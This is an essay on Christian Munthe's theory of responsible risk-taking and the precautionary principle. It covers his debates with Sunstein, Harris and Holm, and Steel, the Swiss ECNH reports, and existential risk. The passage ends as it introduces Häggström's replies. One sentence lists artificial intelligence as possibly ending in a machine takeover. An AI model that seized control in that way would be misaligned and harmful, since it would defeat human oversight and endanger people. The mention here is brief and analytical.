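# Christian Munthe on responsible risk-taking and the regulation of new technology

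## The costs of risk and the costs of caution

Christian Munthe is a professor of practical philosophy at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden who works on the ethics of health, technology and the environment. On his theory of responsible risk-taking, both exposing people to danger and avoiding danger have moral costs, and a responsible decision strikes a defensible balance between them. Munthe (2011) developed the theory in *The Price of Precaution and the Ethics of Risk* to defend precaution in environmental and technology policy against critics who had called the idea unclear, impractical and arbitrary.

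In November 2016, Munthe began work on a report for the Swiss Federal Ethics Committee on Non-Human Biotechnology (ECNH). The committee wanted an analysis of the ethical issues in introducing new biotechnology outside the human domain, with particular attention to precaution. He discussed a draft with its members at a workshop in May 2017 and submitted the final report, *Precaution and Ethics* (2017), that June. The report covers breeding and moving species as well as gene editing, because Munthe counts any controlled action to change organisms or natural systems as biotechnology.

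### Risk, uncertainty and the requirement of precaution

Decision theorists distinguish between risk, uncertainty and ignorance, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* defines as follows. Someone who bets on a die faces *risk*, because they know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability. Under *uncertainty*, they know the outcomes but have no probabilities, or only vague ones. Under *ignorance*, they do not have the full list of outcomes. In ordinary speech, and often in Munthe's writing, "risk" also means a possible harm together with its likelihood. Munthe uses *knowledge gap* for any lack of the facts needed to judge a decision, whether the probabilities are imprecise or nobody has thought of the danger.

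The precautionary principle is a family of legal and ethical norms that permit or require action against possible dangers before there is scientific proof of them. Part of the motive comes from past cases such as asbestos. Regulators disregarded the possible harm while the link to lung disease was unproven, and by the time proof came it was often too late to prevent severe damage. An often-quoted formulation is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This rules out one excuse for inaction but doesn't specify when a government must act. Scientists, lawyers and environmentalists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 went further and put the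 burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, an encyclopedia entry, takes the more demanding kind of norm to be the interesting one for ethics. His own version is the *requirement of precaution*. If an activity may do great harm, we have reason to ensure that nobody undertakes it, unless someone has shown that the risks it imposes are not too serious. This gives a reason against the activity, which other reasons can outweigh. It also leaves three questions open:

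- Which activities "may" do "great harm", so that the requirement applies to them?
- Which risks are "too serious"?
- What counts as "showing" that such risks are absent?

A regulator who counts every imaginable disaster as something that may happen, and who accepts only certainty as proof of safety, will have reason to stop every new technology, while one who waits for proof that a catastrophe is probable will stop very few.

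### Recklessness, negligence and the price of precaution

Two ethical reasons support the requirement. We should avoid exposing people to risks unless this is necessary for sufficiently important benefits, and when we do expose them, we should base the decision on sufficiently good information. Munthe compares failing to do the first to recklessness in law, and failing to do the second to negligence.

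A decision can be reckless without being negligent, and vice versa. Munthe applies the distinction to doctors in *Precaution and Professional Responsibility in Surgery*, a set of lecture slides. A surgeon who knows the odds of a dangerous operation and performs it for a trivial gain is reckless. One who tries a new technique without looking up the available complication rates is negligent, even if the operation's likely benefits turn out to have justified its risks. If a plan is reckless, the agent must add safeguards that improve the balance of risk and benefit, or drop it. If it is negligent, the agent must get better information, or postpone the plan until there is some.

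All of these remedies cost something, and Munthe calls the total the *price of precaution*. It has three parts:

- Safeguards and research use up money, labour and time that could have gone to more certain benefits.
- They can create risks and harms of their own, for instance to the animals in a safety study.
- While people deliberate or gather data, they go without whatever good the activity would have done.

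Sterile crops show how a safeguard can have drawbacks. Sterility keeps modified plants from spreading into the wild, but it also prevents farmers from saving seed for the next year, so only those who can afford to buy seed every year can keep growing the crop. If the crop would have reduced pesticide use, this is also worse for the environment.

Munthe says that precaution "cuts both ways". On his account, excessive caution is not a safe fallback, because an agent who sacrifices too much for the sake of caution exposes people to harm without sufficient reason, which is the failing that caution was meant to prevent.

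### The modified crop

His main illustration first appeared in the 2011 book, and he quotes it at length for the ECNH. Present-day farming does serious environmental damage, partly through toxins and artificial fertilisers. A genetically modified crop would yield a large enough harvest without them. But the crop could eventually alter the ecosystem so much that humans and many sentient animals suffer very serious harm, and scientists currently consider this probable enough to matter.

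If a government refuses to allow the crop until somebody has shown it to be safe enough, every season of testing is another season of damage from the farming that the crop would replace. Testing has no natural end, since researchers can always extend and refine the evidence. A government that kept asking for more would accept real and continuing destruction, without limit, to protect against harm that may never come. Munthe thinks most people would regard this as "moral lunacy".

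Now suppose that farmers plant the crop everywhere at once, without any precautions against the bad scenarios. Munthe expects most people to find this just as preposterous. The price of precaution is too high under the first policy and too low under the second.

Munthe bases both verdicts on what he takes most people to think. That is probably enough for the two extremes, but it does not help in choosing between two years of contained trials and ten. That choice depends on how much certain harm people may, or must, accept now for greater security against possible harm later.

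The example also simplifies the real market. Munthe himself says that commercial genetic modification in farming has mainly produced infertile crops that tolerate herbicides and pesticides, and that companies sell these crops together with the chemicals. Delaying such a crop means giving up much less, so the case for waiting is stronger.

### The paradox objection

A well-known objection to the precautionary principle starts from the same observation, that caution has dangers of its own, and concludes that the principle is useless. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, directs it at a strong version, on which a possible risk to health, safety or the environment is enough to require regulation, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, doesn't complain that this version leads to bad policies. He thinks that it leads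 to no policy whatever. The argument runs as follows:

1. The principle forbids any option that may lead to serious harm.
2. Introducing a new technology may lead to serious harm.
3. Banning it, delaying it or doing nothing may also lead to serious harm.
4. So the principle forbids every option, and nobody can follow it.

The argument depends mainly on the third step, which Sunstein supports with two kinds of cases. In some, regulation deprives people of benefits. Lengthy testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from patients who need them. In others, regulation creates substitute risks, since a country that bans nuclear power, for example, may burn more coal.

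This can happen within a single rule, such as the limit on arsenic in American drinking water. Officials proposed lowering the limit from fifty parts per billion to ten, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. Estimates of the lives saved ranged from about five to 112 a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would shut down local water companies and drive people to private wells with even more arsenic. Under a principle of avoiding every possible danger, officials would have to both tighten the limit and leave it alone.

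Sunstein argues that so many people still find the principle helpful because they notice only some of the dangers in a situation. For example, they feel losses more keenly than forgone gains and tend to think of nature as benign, so the new technology looks like the only threat.

The philosophers John Harris and Søren Holm reached a similar conclusion from medicine. *Extending Human Lifespan and the Precautionary Paradox* (2002) responds to Walter Glannon, who had urged a long pause before anyone develops life-extending therapies. One of Glannon's examples was the sickle cell gene variant, which protects against malaria when a person has one copy but causes sickle cell disease when they have two. Thousands of people will die of the disease during the pause, and that harm should make us hesitate to leave the variant alone, even though doing so may seem cautious.

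They also argue that nobody can prove an activity harmless, because "this will never cause that effect" is a general claim about future cases, which nobody can inspect in advance. They add that a ban that lasts until there is enough evidence may prevent anyone from gathering it. Uncertainty about genetically modified plants was greatest before anyone had made one, so a strict rule would have forbidden commercial planting, the large field trials that could have informed the decision, the small trials before those, and even the first plant in the laboratory.

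Munthe accepts much of this. He agrees that a principle forbidding whatever might pose a major danger would forbid everything, as would one forbidding whatever we don't know with certainty to be safe, and he rejects such principles. He makes the same objection to the German philosopher Hans Jonas's proposal for an absolute ban on risking the extermination of humanity, because every option carries some slight risk of that.

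But the objection defeats only some versions of the precautionary principle. It applies only if "may" covers any conceivable harm, "show" means "prove with certainty", and the remedy is a prohibition that ignores the dangers of prohibiting. The requirement of precaution does not specify any of these. One can set a threshold of likelihood or gravity below which the requirement does not apply, judge whether a risk is too serious by comparing all the options, including the status quo, and ask for a standard of proof that people can meet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise attributes Harris and Holm's complaint to a common misconception about the burden of proof, which need only require evidence of safety up to some threshold.

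Harris and Holm thought they had covered this. They describe their formulation as fairly weak and infer that if it fails, any stronger one must fail too. But it is hardly weak, since it requires measures that effectively prevent even the possibility of harm, including unlikely harm. The requirement of precaution does not demand this.

Munthe and Sunstein disagree less than they first appear to. Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, and calls them important. They disagree about whether any version between those and the strong one is worth having. According to Munthe, Sunstein later held that the only alternative to the flawed versions is standard cost-benefit analysis, which favours the option with the highest expected value. Munthe objects that this assumes, without argument, that every version of the principle that departs from cost-benefit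 analysis lacks justification. He seems right about that, though his objection shows only that a justified version remains possible. A defender of precaution still has to produce one that is both consistent and distinctive. Munthe's own proposal gives possible harms more moral weight than possible benefits of the same size.

### Conditions on any sound account

Munthe uses this debate to identify conditions that an acceptable version must meet. He presents them as an emerging consensus about method among people who still disagree about how much precaution is right.

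The standards must not be arbitrary. A reason that counts against one technology must count equally against any other that is similar in the relevant respects. This rules out some familiar arguments on both sides. If large benefits were enough to exempt a technology from safety rules, the rules for medicines and for toxic chemicals at work would have to be abolished too. Opponents of genetically modified crops often cite the chance of widespread, irreversible effects on ecosystems, but they accept more traditional methods that share most or all of those risks. The complaint that farmers come to depend on a single seller also applies to many pharmaceuticals. None of this shows that modified crops are acceptable, since an opponent can still be consistent by judging the other cases more strictly.

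The account must also avoid two kinds of paradox. Some principles forbid everything an agent could do, while others require an agent both to perform an action and to refrain from it, because both options are dangerous.

Proportionality follows from these two conditions. The mere presence of a risk, a knowledge gap or a benefit can't settle a decision. A risky activity needs a substantial enough chance of benefit to justify it, and a justified precaution should take the least burdensome form that achieves the intended level of safety. Daniel Steel, another philosopher of precaution, uses the term "proportionality" more narrowly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asks that a version of the precautionary principle not recommend against its own precautions, and that it select the least burdensome of those it can consistently recommend.

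There should be no built-in preference for old or new technology. Age can matter indirectly, since long use gives people time to document a technology's effects and learn how it works. But familiarity also leads people to overestimate their knowledge of a practice and its safety, and an established method may be causing damage that builds up unnoticed. The opposite bias toward novelty, which Munthe calls "technology optimism", is no better justified.

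Finally, a decision-maker has to compare each option with the alternatives. Many regulators test a new product against a fixed level of safety and ignore how safe the existing practice is. In the crop example, such a test would measure the possible harm from the new plant but leave out the damage farmers will continue to do if the regulator rejects the plant.

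## The weight given to harm and to benefit

A decision-maker who has listed the alternatives must still judge how large a possible benefit has to be to justify a possible harm. Risk analysts usually compare *expected values*, which are the size of each outcome multiplied by its probability. A one in four chance of losing 80, for example, has an expected value of −20. *Risk neutrality*, a term Munthe takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, is the view that an expected harm and an expected benefit of equal size cancel out.

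### Risk neutrality as the minimum

In *The Price of Precaution*, a set of lecture slides that draws on his 2011 book, Munthe places degrees of precaution on a scale. At one end is extreme precaution, such as refusing to allow the modified crop for as long as anyone could still refine the evidence. At the other end, the decision-maker completely ignores the possibility that an activity may do great harm. Risk neutrality lies in between. Munthe calls anything less cautious than neutrality an irresponsible lack of precaution, and he looks for responsible decisions between neutrality and extreme precaution.

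One can express the scale as a single number, w, although this notation is not Munthe's:

balance = expected benefit − w × expected harm

A risk-neutral decision-maker sets w, the weight of harms relative to benefits, at 1. If w is below 1, harms count for less than benefits of the same size, and at 0 they count for nothing. If w is above 1, harms count for more, and Munthe calls this extra importance the *weight of evil*. In extreme precaution, w grows without limit, so that even a slight risk of harm outweighs any benefit.

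Munthe treats 1 as the minimum because he thinks a harm always matters at least as much as a benefit of the same size. He sets aside differences in likelihood, especially serious kinds of harm, and questions of justice in who bears the harms. On this view, imposing a risk on people is at least as irresponsible as depriving them of an equally large chance of benefit. The view rests on intuition, but few people will dispute it, because anyone who did would have to think it worse to withhold a benefit than to inflict a harm of equal size.

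Munthe follows Hansson in thinking that most societies are biased in favour of new technology, so even risk neutrality, the minimum, may require much more precaution than they now take. Hansson has also suggested that the call for precaution may be only a complaint that actual decisions fall short of neutrality. If he is right, ordinary cost-benefit analysis without the bias would be enough, which is close to what Sunstein came to believe. Munthe therefore needs a separate argument for going beyond neutrality.

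### Hans Jonas's absolute ban

Jonas's absolute ban on risking the extermination of humanity goes much further than neutrality. Munthe objects that it would forbid every option, because every option carries some risk of extermination.

People can comply with a ban on murder by not murdering, but they couldn't comply with a ban on imposing risks, because no choice guarantees that a risk is zero. Munthe concludes that an ethics of risk has to direct people to choose less serious risks over more serious ones, which requires comparing likelihoods as well as outcomes.

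A follower of Jonas could instead adopt a weaker rule that requires whichever option makes extermination least likely. People could actually follow this rule, but it would require any sacrifice, even a famine, to slightly reduce an already tiny probability, so it would still conflict with proportionality.

Munthe leaves room for another kind of strict rule, which limits how decision-makers add up harms and benefits across people. Such a rule might forbid exposing one person to a grave danger so that many others can each gain a little. It would preserve Immanuel Kant's idea that nobody may treat a person merely as a means to other people's ends. But most environmental risks come from many small contributions. To prevent the total harm, a state has to restrict people who are not individually creating an unacceptable risk, and traditional theories of rights have trouble justifying that much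 force. Munthe thinks that such a rule may still be possible, but that nobody has yet worked one out.

### The argument from lotteries

Munthe argues for giving harm extra weight mainly by comparing two lotteries. One offers even odds of winning or losing €1, and the other offers even odds of winning or losing €10,000. Both have an expected value of zero, so a risk-neutral person should be indifferent between them. Most people are not, because much more is at stake in the second.

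This may show only that extra money is worth less to people the more they have. Suppose someone has savings of €20,000 and their well-being rises with the logarithm of their wealth, a common simple assumption in economics. Losing €10,000 lowers their well-being by 0.69 units, while winning €10,000 raises it by only 0.41. The expected change is −0.14, compared with practically zero for the €1 lottery. Someone who is risk-neutral about well-being will therefore avoid the larger lottery without giving harm extra weight.

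Munthe (2020) restates the larger lottery as a gamble between losing all one's possessions and doubling them. This makes the problem worse, since most people would suffer far more from losing everything than they would gain from owning twice as much. Both versions count against an analyst who adds up sums of money and ignores what the money means to people. But the analyst could correct that mistake and remain risk-neutral.

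Munthe also gives a moral version. One gamble decides whether you keep or break a minor promise to a friend, and the other decides whether you murder a friend. He says it is clearly worth risking the broken promise to avoid risking the murder. That is true, but a risk-neutral person would agree. Not murdering somebody just leaves things as they were, so it isn't a benefit as large as the harm of murder. If a broken promise has a value of −1, a murder −1,000, and the other outcomes 0, the gambles have expected values of −0.5 and −500.

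In a fair test, the possible gain must be as large as the possible loss. Many people would refuse a gamble that is equally likely to make them kill one friend or save another friend's life. This gives Munthe some support, but they may be responding to a special prohibition on killing. A better test would be a public health programme that is as likely to cause ten accidental deaths as to prevent ten. If people reject that programme but don't mind one that is equally likely to cause or prevent ten colds, they seem to give extra weight to harm. It is much less obvious that most people would answer this way.

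Even if the lottery argument succeeded, it would not show how much extra weight harm should get. If every harm counted just 1.1 times as much as an equal benefit, the €10,000 lottery would have a value of −500 and the €1 lottery a value of −0.05.

Munthe's more direct reason for giving harm extra weight is the common belief that harming someone is morally worse than failing to give them an equal benefit. That belief doesn't depend on any lottery, but it requires a way to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them.

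### An illustrative calculation

The figures below are illustrative and not Munthe's. A technology has a 0.6 chance of producing a benefit of 100 and a 0.1 chance of causing a harm of 400.

| Weighting | Benefit side | Harm side | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and benefit count equally | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| Harm counts double | 60 | 80 | −20 |
| Harm counts double, and so does the removal of existing harm | 120 | 80 | +40 |

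The technology is worth introducing if harm and benefit are weighted equally, but not if harm counts double. The verdict changes when harm counts 1.5 times as much as benefit (60 ÷ 40 = 1.5).

The last row assumes that the benefit comes from removing damage that is already occurring, as with the modified crop. If damage counts double when the technology causes it, it is hard to see why the same kind of damage should not also count double when the technology ends it. But if both the harm and the benefit count double, the verdict is the same as under risk neutrality.

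So the result depends on what the decision-maker classes as harm. Munthe says that one can see ending a harmful activity as a benefit, and continuing to withhold a benefit as a harm. If every forgone benefit counted as a harm, the extra weight would apply to everything and make no difference, so he needs a baseline for measuring harm. The crop brings a benefit by reducing pollution if the baseline is the present state of the world, but it reduces a harm if the baseline is an unpolluted environment.

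Munthe seems to use the present state as the baseline. He says that in the crop example, giving harm more weight means accepting more of the damage from current farming. This follows only if that continuing damage isn't given more weight too. This is odd for a theory that began by denying that inaction is a safe fallback. A regulator who used the other baseline would often reach the opposite decision.

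### Two proposals for the weight

*The Black Hole Challenge* (Munthe 2019) describes two ways of setting the weight, both from the 2011 book. In the simpler one, the weight rises with the size of the possible harm. A decision-maker might count a minor injury at its ordinary value, a serious accident at twice its value and a catastrophe at ten times its value. (These multiples are again only illustrative.) It is then reasonable to accept a higher price of precaution to avoid a larger harm.

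This proposal makes the weight depend only on the harm, not on what else people could do. The second proposal, *relative progressiveness*, makes the weight depend on whether there is a *good-enough option*, an available alternative with a satisfactory mix of benefits, risks and knowledge gaps. If there is one, the risks of more dangerous options become harder to justify. The good-enough option may be current practice or something nobody has introduced yet, such as a modified version of an existing method, or a more cautious version of the new technology that costs more or achieves less.

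For example, if a serious disease has no treatment, doctors may try a new drug after fairly little testing. Some testing is still needed, because the drug's side effects could be worse than the disease. If a decent treatment exists, doctors should demand more evidence for the new drug while patients continue to use the existing treatment.

In the illustrative calculation, a decision-maker might set the weight at 1.2 when there is no good-enough option and at 2 when there is one. Because the break-even point is 1.5, the same technology would be acceptable in the first situation but not in the second. It could still be acceptable when there is a good-enough option if the benefit were more likely. If the chance of the benefit were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the balance at the higher weight would be 90 − 80 = +10.

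A risk-neutral decision-maker can already agree with part of this. If patients already have a decent treatment, a new drug offers them less additional benefit, and a smaller benefit justifies less risk. Relative progressiveness makes a difference only if the additional benefit is the same in both situations. Suppose one drug would add twenty years to a short life, and another would add twenty equally good years to a life that is already very long. A risk-neutral person would accept the same risk for either, but Munthe's proposal requires the second drug to be safer.

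Munthe calls the idea "indirectly sufficientarianist". Sufficientarians hold that what matters most morally is that people have enough. He applies this view to options, so that gambling for more becomes less acceptable once people can have enough safely.

### People in dire circumstances

On this view, people in dire circumstances may take greater risks because they have no good-enough option. A country whose people are going hungry may plant a promising but poorly understood crop that a well-fed country should study for longer. Munthe thinks that in most of Europe, where the situation is good on the whole, precaution can justify quite large sacrifices, and even larger ones if the technology would only help a company keep its market share.

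This permission depends on nobody else being able to provide and pay for a safer solution. If somebody can, there is a good-enough option and the required precaution rises again, but the duty to pay passes to those who are better off. Munthe adds that researchers in rich countries may take somewhat greater risks to solve important problems for people in dire circumstances, if physical barriers can contain the more serious dangers.

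The condition seems fair to the poor as long as the rich meet their obligations. When the rich could help but don't, it is unclear whether the safer solution still counts as available. If it does, poor people must go without both the risky technology and the safe one because the rich failed to help. It would be more sensible to count only the help poor people can actually get, and to blame the rich for the added risk. The danger may also spread. A modified organism can cross a border into countries that are also poor and had no part in the decision, and one population's desperation doesn't obviously justify exposing another to harm.

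### What makes an option good enough

All of this depends on what counts as good enough, and Munthe considers two kinds of standard. On a relative standard, every situation has a good-enough option, which is a compromise between the most and least ambitious alternatives. On an absolute standard, an option must reach a fixed level, and in some situations every option may reach it or none may.

He tests the relative standard with two cases about life expectancy. In one, everybody can already expect to live 300 years, and a new technology might extend this to 400 or 500, with some unclear risks. All three lifespans seem more than good enough, so hardly any additional risk seems worth taking. In the other, the possible lifespans are 30, 40 and 50 years, and none seems good enough. A relative standard would pick out the middle option in both cases, so it would miss this difference.

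The cases count against a standard that always selects the middle, but they are weaker evidence for relative progressiveness itself, for the same reason that the €10,000 lottery was weak evidence for the weight of evil. If a person's four-hundredth year adds less to their life than their fortieth, a risk-neutral person would also take fewer risks to get it. To support Munthe, the judgement would have to hold even if every added year were equally good.

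Munthe prefers an absolute standard but admits that he has not worked out what it should be. In the ECNH report, however, he says that an option may be satisfactory in one context and unsatisfactory in another, depending on the alternatives, which sounds like a relative standard. The lifespan cases suggest why the relative standard is hard to give up. A life expectancy of 50 would have been excellent in most past societies, and people there might reasonably have refused to risk it. A defender of the absolute standard would have to say that it was never good enough, however content people were. An absolute standard also creates a sharp boundary, since two countries with nearly the same living conditions could fall on opposite sides of it and face very different limits on risk.

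Munthe's 2011 book has a section on the problems of relative progressiveness. Its headings in the table of contents include the lack of numerical exactness, the size of the weight, and what makes a mix of risks and chances acceptable.

### Reviews and replies

Niklas Möller reviewed the book in the philosophy journal *Theoria*. Munthe (2013) quotes the review's overall judgement on a blog and mentions that it also contains criticism. Möller found the main argument for the requirement of precaution convincing and the defence of its practical usability plausible. He praised the book for raising questions of justification and method that others had neglected.

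In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel objected to the theory. Munthe (2015) reports two of Steel's objections and replies to them in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, a review essay on the book.

Steel thinks that Munthe's condition against forbidding every option misunderstands consistency, which for Steel means that a principle must not recommend against its own precautions. Munthe replies that Steel's condition determines whether a given principle can support a particular precaution, while his own helps determine which principles are acceptable in the first place. On Steel's condition, a principle that forbids everything would support no precaution, but this would make it useless, not wrong, like a rule against torturing unicorns. Munthe seems right that one can accept both conditions.

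Steel also wants to defend precaution without controversial ethical theory, and says that Munthe assumes a non-consequentialist perspective. (Consequentialists judge actions by how good or bad their results are.) Munthe answers that he questions whether any established family of ethical theory, consequentialist or not, can deal with risk. He adds that Steel can't avoid ethics either, since a rule to choose the least burdensome precaution doesn't determine which level of precaution decision-makers should aim for.

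Munthe's reply about the level of precaution is convincing, but Steel's complaint still has some force against the extra weight Munthe gives to bad results. A consequentialist can give bad results more weight than good ones. But Munthe justifies the extra weight by relying on the belief that harming someone is worse than failing to benefit them when the results are equally bad, and that belief is harder to fit into a consequentialist theory.

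## Gaps in knowledge and the option of waiting

A decision-maker needs probabilities to weigh an expected harm against an expected benefit, and further research could change any of them. The decision-maker must therefore judge whether to act on the present evidence or wait for better evidence, and how much time and money to spend on getting it. Munthe calls this the problem of knowledge gaps.

The size of a gap in knowledge depends partly on the standard for judging outcomes. A reliable estimate that a measure will prevent between 100 and 500 deaths leaves no gap if a health agency only needs to know that range, but it is insufficient if the agency's rules require an exact number.

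Institutions often settle by convention when to stop gathering evidence. Courts have procedural rules about evidence, and drug regulators specify what kinds of studies a company must submit. Munthe accepts such conventions for ordinary decisions, even if nobody can show why inquiry should stop exactly where they say, because reaching a decision at some point matters more than becoming a little more certain. But whoever designs the convention still needs some idea of how much evidence is enough.

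### The value of information

Economists and decision theorists standardly hold that information is valuable because it can change a decision for the better. On this view, it is worth searching for as long as the expected improvement outweighs the time and resources the search takes.

The technology with a 0.6 chance of a benefit of 100 and a 0.1 chance of a harm of 400 illustrates the method. These figures are again illustrative and not Munthe's. The example assumes that harm and benefit count equally, that a study would settle whether the harm will occur, and that each year of waiting reduces the value of the outcome by 10. If the study finds that the harm will occur, the decision-maker abandons the technology, for a value of 0. Otherwise they introduce it and can expect a benefit of 60. There is a 0.9 chance that the study will rule out the harm, so acting after the study is worth 0.9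 × 60 = 54, before subtracting the loss from waiting. The table compares this with a case in which the harm is less likely.

| Chance of harm | Acting now | Acting after the study | Gain from the study | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 54 | 34 | 3.4 years |
| 0.02 | 52 | 58.8 | 6.8 | 0.68 years |

The answer therefore depends on the probability of harm, which the decision-maker doesn't know. A preliminary study could narrow the range of estimates, but it would also take time, and the decision-maker would first have to decide whether it was worth doing.

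Munthe calls the value-of-information approach "mostly normatively inert or arbitrary". Its most developed versions, such as the philosopher Per-Erik Malmnäs's, can show that some gaps are harmless because closing them would not change the decision. Munthe thinks the approach leaves most gaps unresolved, and that going further requires a limit on costs that it does not justify.

Munthe points out in his report for the ECNH that the calculation also presupposes an ethical standard. Nobody can say whether new information would change the right decision without knowing what makes a decision right. If harm counts double in the example, the longest worthwhile delay rises from 3.4 to 5.4 years at the higher probability, and from 0.68 to 1.48 years at the lower one.

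The second point seems correct, but the first is overstated. Even a decision-maker who can't choose between the two probabilities learns something from the table, since a six-month delay is worthwhile on both and a four-year delay on neither. For delays in between, they could average the probabilities. If they found the two equally credible, they would use 0.06, and the study would justify a delay of about two years. Munthe could reply that this judgement of credibility also needs a justification, and that more research might change it. That is true, but any method for deciding under uncertainty has to accept some judgements without further justification or research.

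### Waiting as one more option

Munthe's own solution starts from the principle that it is always ethically desirable to base decisions on firmer information. There is therefore always a moral reason to narrow a knowledge gap before acting. This reason is never conclusive, because waiting has drawbacks and an agent has to weigh the reason for waiting against everything else at stake.

The agent can then decide how long to wait as part of the same choice, by comparing options such as postponing the technology for one or five years of study, using it now, and never using it. Each delay has its own benefits, risks and costs.

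Munthe adds that a delay can't go on indefinitely. At some point, people will know about as much about the new technology as they knew about earlier ones when they accepted those for assessment. This gives regulators a rough point at which to stop waiting, and it follows from his demand that they treat similar cases alike. It works only if they asked for a sensible amount of evidence in the earlier cases.

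The solution also doesn't specify how strong the reason for better information is. In the example, if firmer knowledge had a moral value of 5 beyond its effect on the decision, it would justify waiting another half a year, and a value of 50 would justify another five years. Munthe criticises the value of information for relying on an unjustified standard, but his own account needs one too.

Daniel Steel explains differently why evidence matters. He uses the term *epistemic precaution* for care about the quality of the evidence behind a decision, and he cites historical and other evidence that such care leads to better results. Steel thus values good evidence as a means, while Munthe treats it as a basic moral consideration, since he holds that relying on information one could have improved is itself a moral drawback. Munthe also mentions a third possibility, which he has explored with Simon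 Knutsson, that seeking better evidence is part of being a virtuous person.

The first two views differ about information that cannot change the decision. Suppose a regulator knows that the chance of harm is either 0.01 or 0.02, and that the technology is acceptable in both cases. On an instrumental view, the regulator has no reason to find out which. If there is always a reason to get better information, as Munthe says, the regulator still has some reason to investigate. This seems wrong, or at least the reason must be very weak. The negligent surgeon who never looks up the complication rates doesn't show otherwise, because he could not have known that the rates would turn out to be acceptable.

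But Munthe has good reason not to leave the matter to theorists of evidence. In a case like the modified crop, deciding how much evidence to gather also means deciding who bears which harms.

### The Swiss committee's view

The ECNH, the committee that commissioned Munthe's report, published its own a year later. *Precaution in the environmental field* (2018) discusses two kinds of limited knowledge that can create a duty of precaution. Under *uncertainty*, experts know what damage could occur but can only estimate its likelihood roughly, for example by calling the chance of an avalanche high or low. Under *vagueness*, there are scientifically plausible signs of possible damage, but nobody can make even a rough estimate. The committee's example is a permanent store for nuclear waste, which must stay safe for so long that present knowledge of geology and biology is inadequate.

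The committee treats total ignorance differently. It says that we "cannot react to ignorance", and holds that there can be no duty of precaution if nobody has any idea what the damage might be and there are no scientific grounds for fear.

Munthe counts dangers that nobody has identified as gaps in knowledge, so on his account they too are a reason to seek better information. He seems right, because people can look for unknown harms even though they can't build barriers against them. In drug trials, doctors do this by recording every illness among the patients, including ones that nobody predicted. There may also be general grounds for suspicion even if nobody can describe a particular disaster. Munthe, for example, treats interaction with a complex ecosystem as a sign of potentially serious knowledge gaps.

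The ECNH's members unanimously hold that once there are plausible signs of serious damage, those whose actions raise the fear must show that the damage is extremely improbable or scientifically absurd. The committee rejects a stricter rule that would presume danger in everything people do, because it would restrict freedom too much. *The Idea of Precaution* (2018), a journal article with much the same argument, leaves open whether its conclusions hold outside environmental policy, for example in health care.

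This standard of proof is more demanding than Munthe's. Under his requirement of precaution, someone must show that the risks are not too serious, which depends on the benefits and the alternatives. The modified crop would fail the committee's test, because scientists consider the bad outcome probable enough to matter, but it might still pass Munthe's if current farming were destructive enough. In practice, the difference may be smaller, because failing the test leads to precautionary measures that the ECNH says must be proportionate, and these don't have to include a ban. When people feared that the first astronauts on the Moon might bring back dangerous microbes, the authorities quarantined the astronauts on their return instead of cancelling the landing.

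The committee also compares two families of ethical theory. Consequentialists weigh the chances of benefit against the risks. Deontologists, who judge actions by the duties people have toward others, ask whether the risk to each individual is acceptable. Strict deontologists forbid any action that could cause the relevant kind of damage, while moderate ones allow risks below a threshold. Munthe's theory depends on weighing opportunities against risks. According to the ECNH, deontological theories do not permit this, although deontologists disagree about opportunities to fulfil positive duties, such as a duty to help people.

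The ECNH concludes that consequentialist and deontological theories largely agree in practice, because both require more information when knowledge is limited. But they agree mainly about when to start investigating. A consequentialist may stop when further information costs too much, even if the risk is still unclear. A moderate deontologist has to keep investigating until there is enough evidence that the risk is below the threshold, or else abandon the activity. The ECNH admits in a footnote that it is unclear how to set this threshold and how to tell when there is enough information.

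### Existential risk

In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe argues that the problem becomes much harder with existential risks, by which he means gaps in knowledge that leave open the possibility of destroying everything, or almost everything, of value. In ordinary cases, reaching a decision eventually becomes more important than further certainty. If everything is at stake, it is hard to see what could be important enough to justify ending the investigation. Each existential risk then acts like a black hole, drawing in all the time and money people could have spent on anything else. Choosing the cheapest precautions doesn't help, because people could always spend more to increase safety further.

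He distinguishes threats that exist whatever people do, such as a large meteorite, from threats that arise from otherwise valuable activities, such as a new biotechnology that gets out of control in nature. The argument is much stronger for the first kind. In the earlier example, the study can never be worth more than 60, however terrible the harm, because the decision-maker can avoid the harm by rejecting the technology. At a cost of 10 a year, waiting more than six years would never be worthwhile. An extreme harm would be a reason to abandon the technology, but not to study it forever. No such decision can remove the threat of a meteorite, so the value of finding and preventing that danger grows without limit as the harm grows.

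The distinction no longer holds if rejecting a technology is also extremely dangerous. Munthe makes this point in his lecture slides, whose three main examples are artificial intelligence, the Large Hadron Collider and space technology. AI may lead to better collective decisions and wealth for everyone, or it may undermine civilisations and end in a machine takeover. He also lists it among the technologies that may be necessary to prevent other extreme risks, so halting its development could create such a risk.

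Spending everything on protection, even against meteorites, would be self-defeating, because a society that stopped growing food to pay for space travel would destroy itself sooner than any meteorite was likely to. The upper limit on spending is still very high, since people could give up schools, art and most medicine without endangering the species.

### Pascal's wager and Häggström's replies

The argument began as a provocation on Munthe's blog, Philosophical Comment, in February 2015. He asked why people who worry about existential risk don't all attend mass. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal had argued that it is rational to bet on God's existence, however weak the evidence, because the possible outcomes are eternal salvation and eternal damnation. Munthe saw the same reasoning in calls to spend a great deal on technology for leaving the Earth because a catastrophe might happen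 and the technology might prevent it. Both arguments rely on the mere possibility of an enormous outcome and ignore other uses of the resources, such as reducing global poverty.

The posts led to a debate in Stockholm with Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, who also responded in his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016). Munthe identifies three replies.

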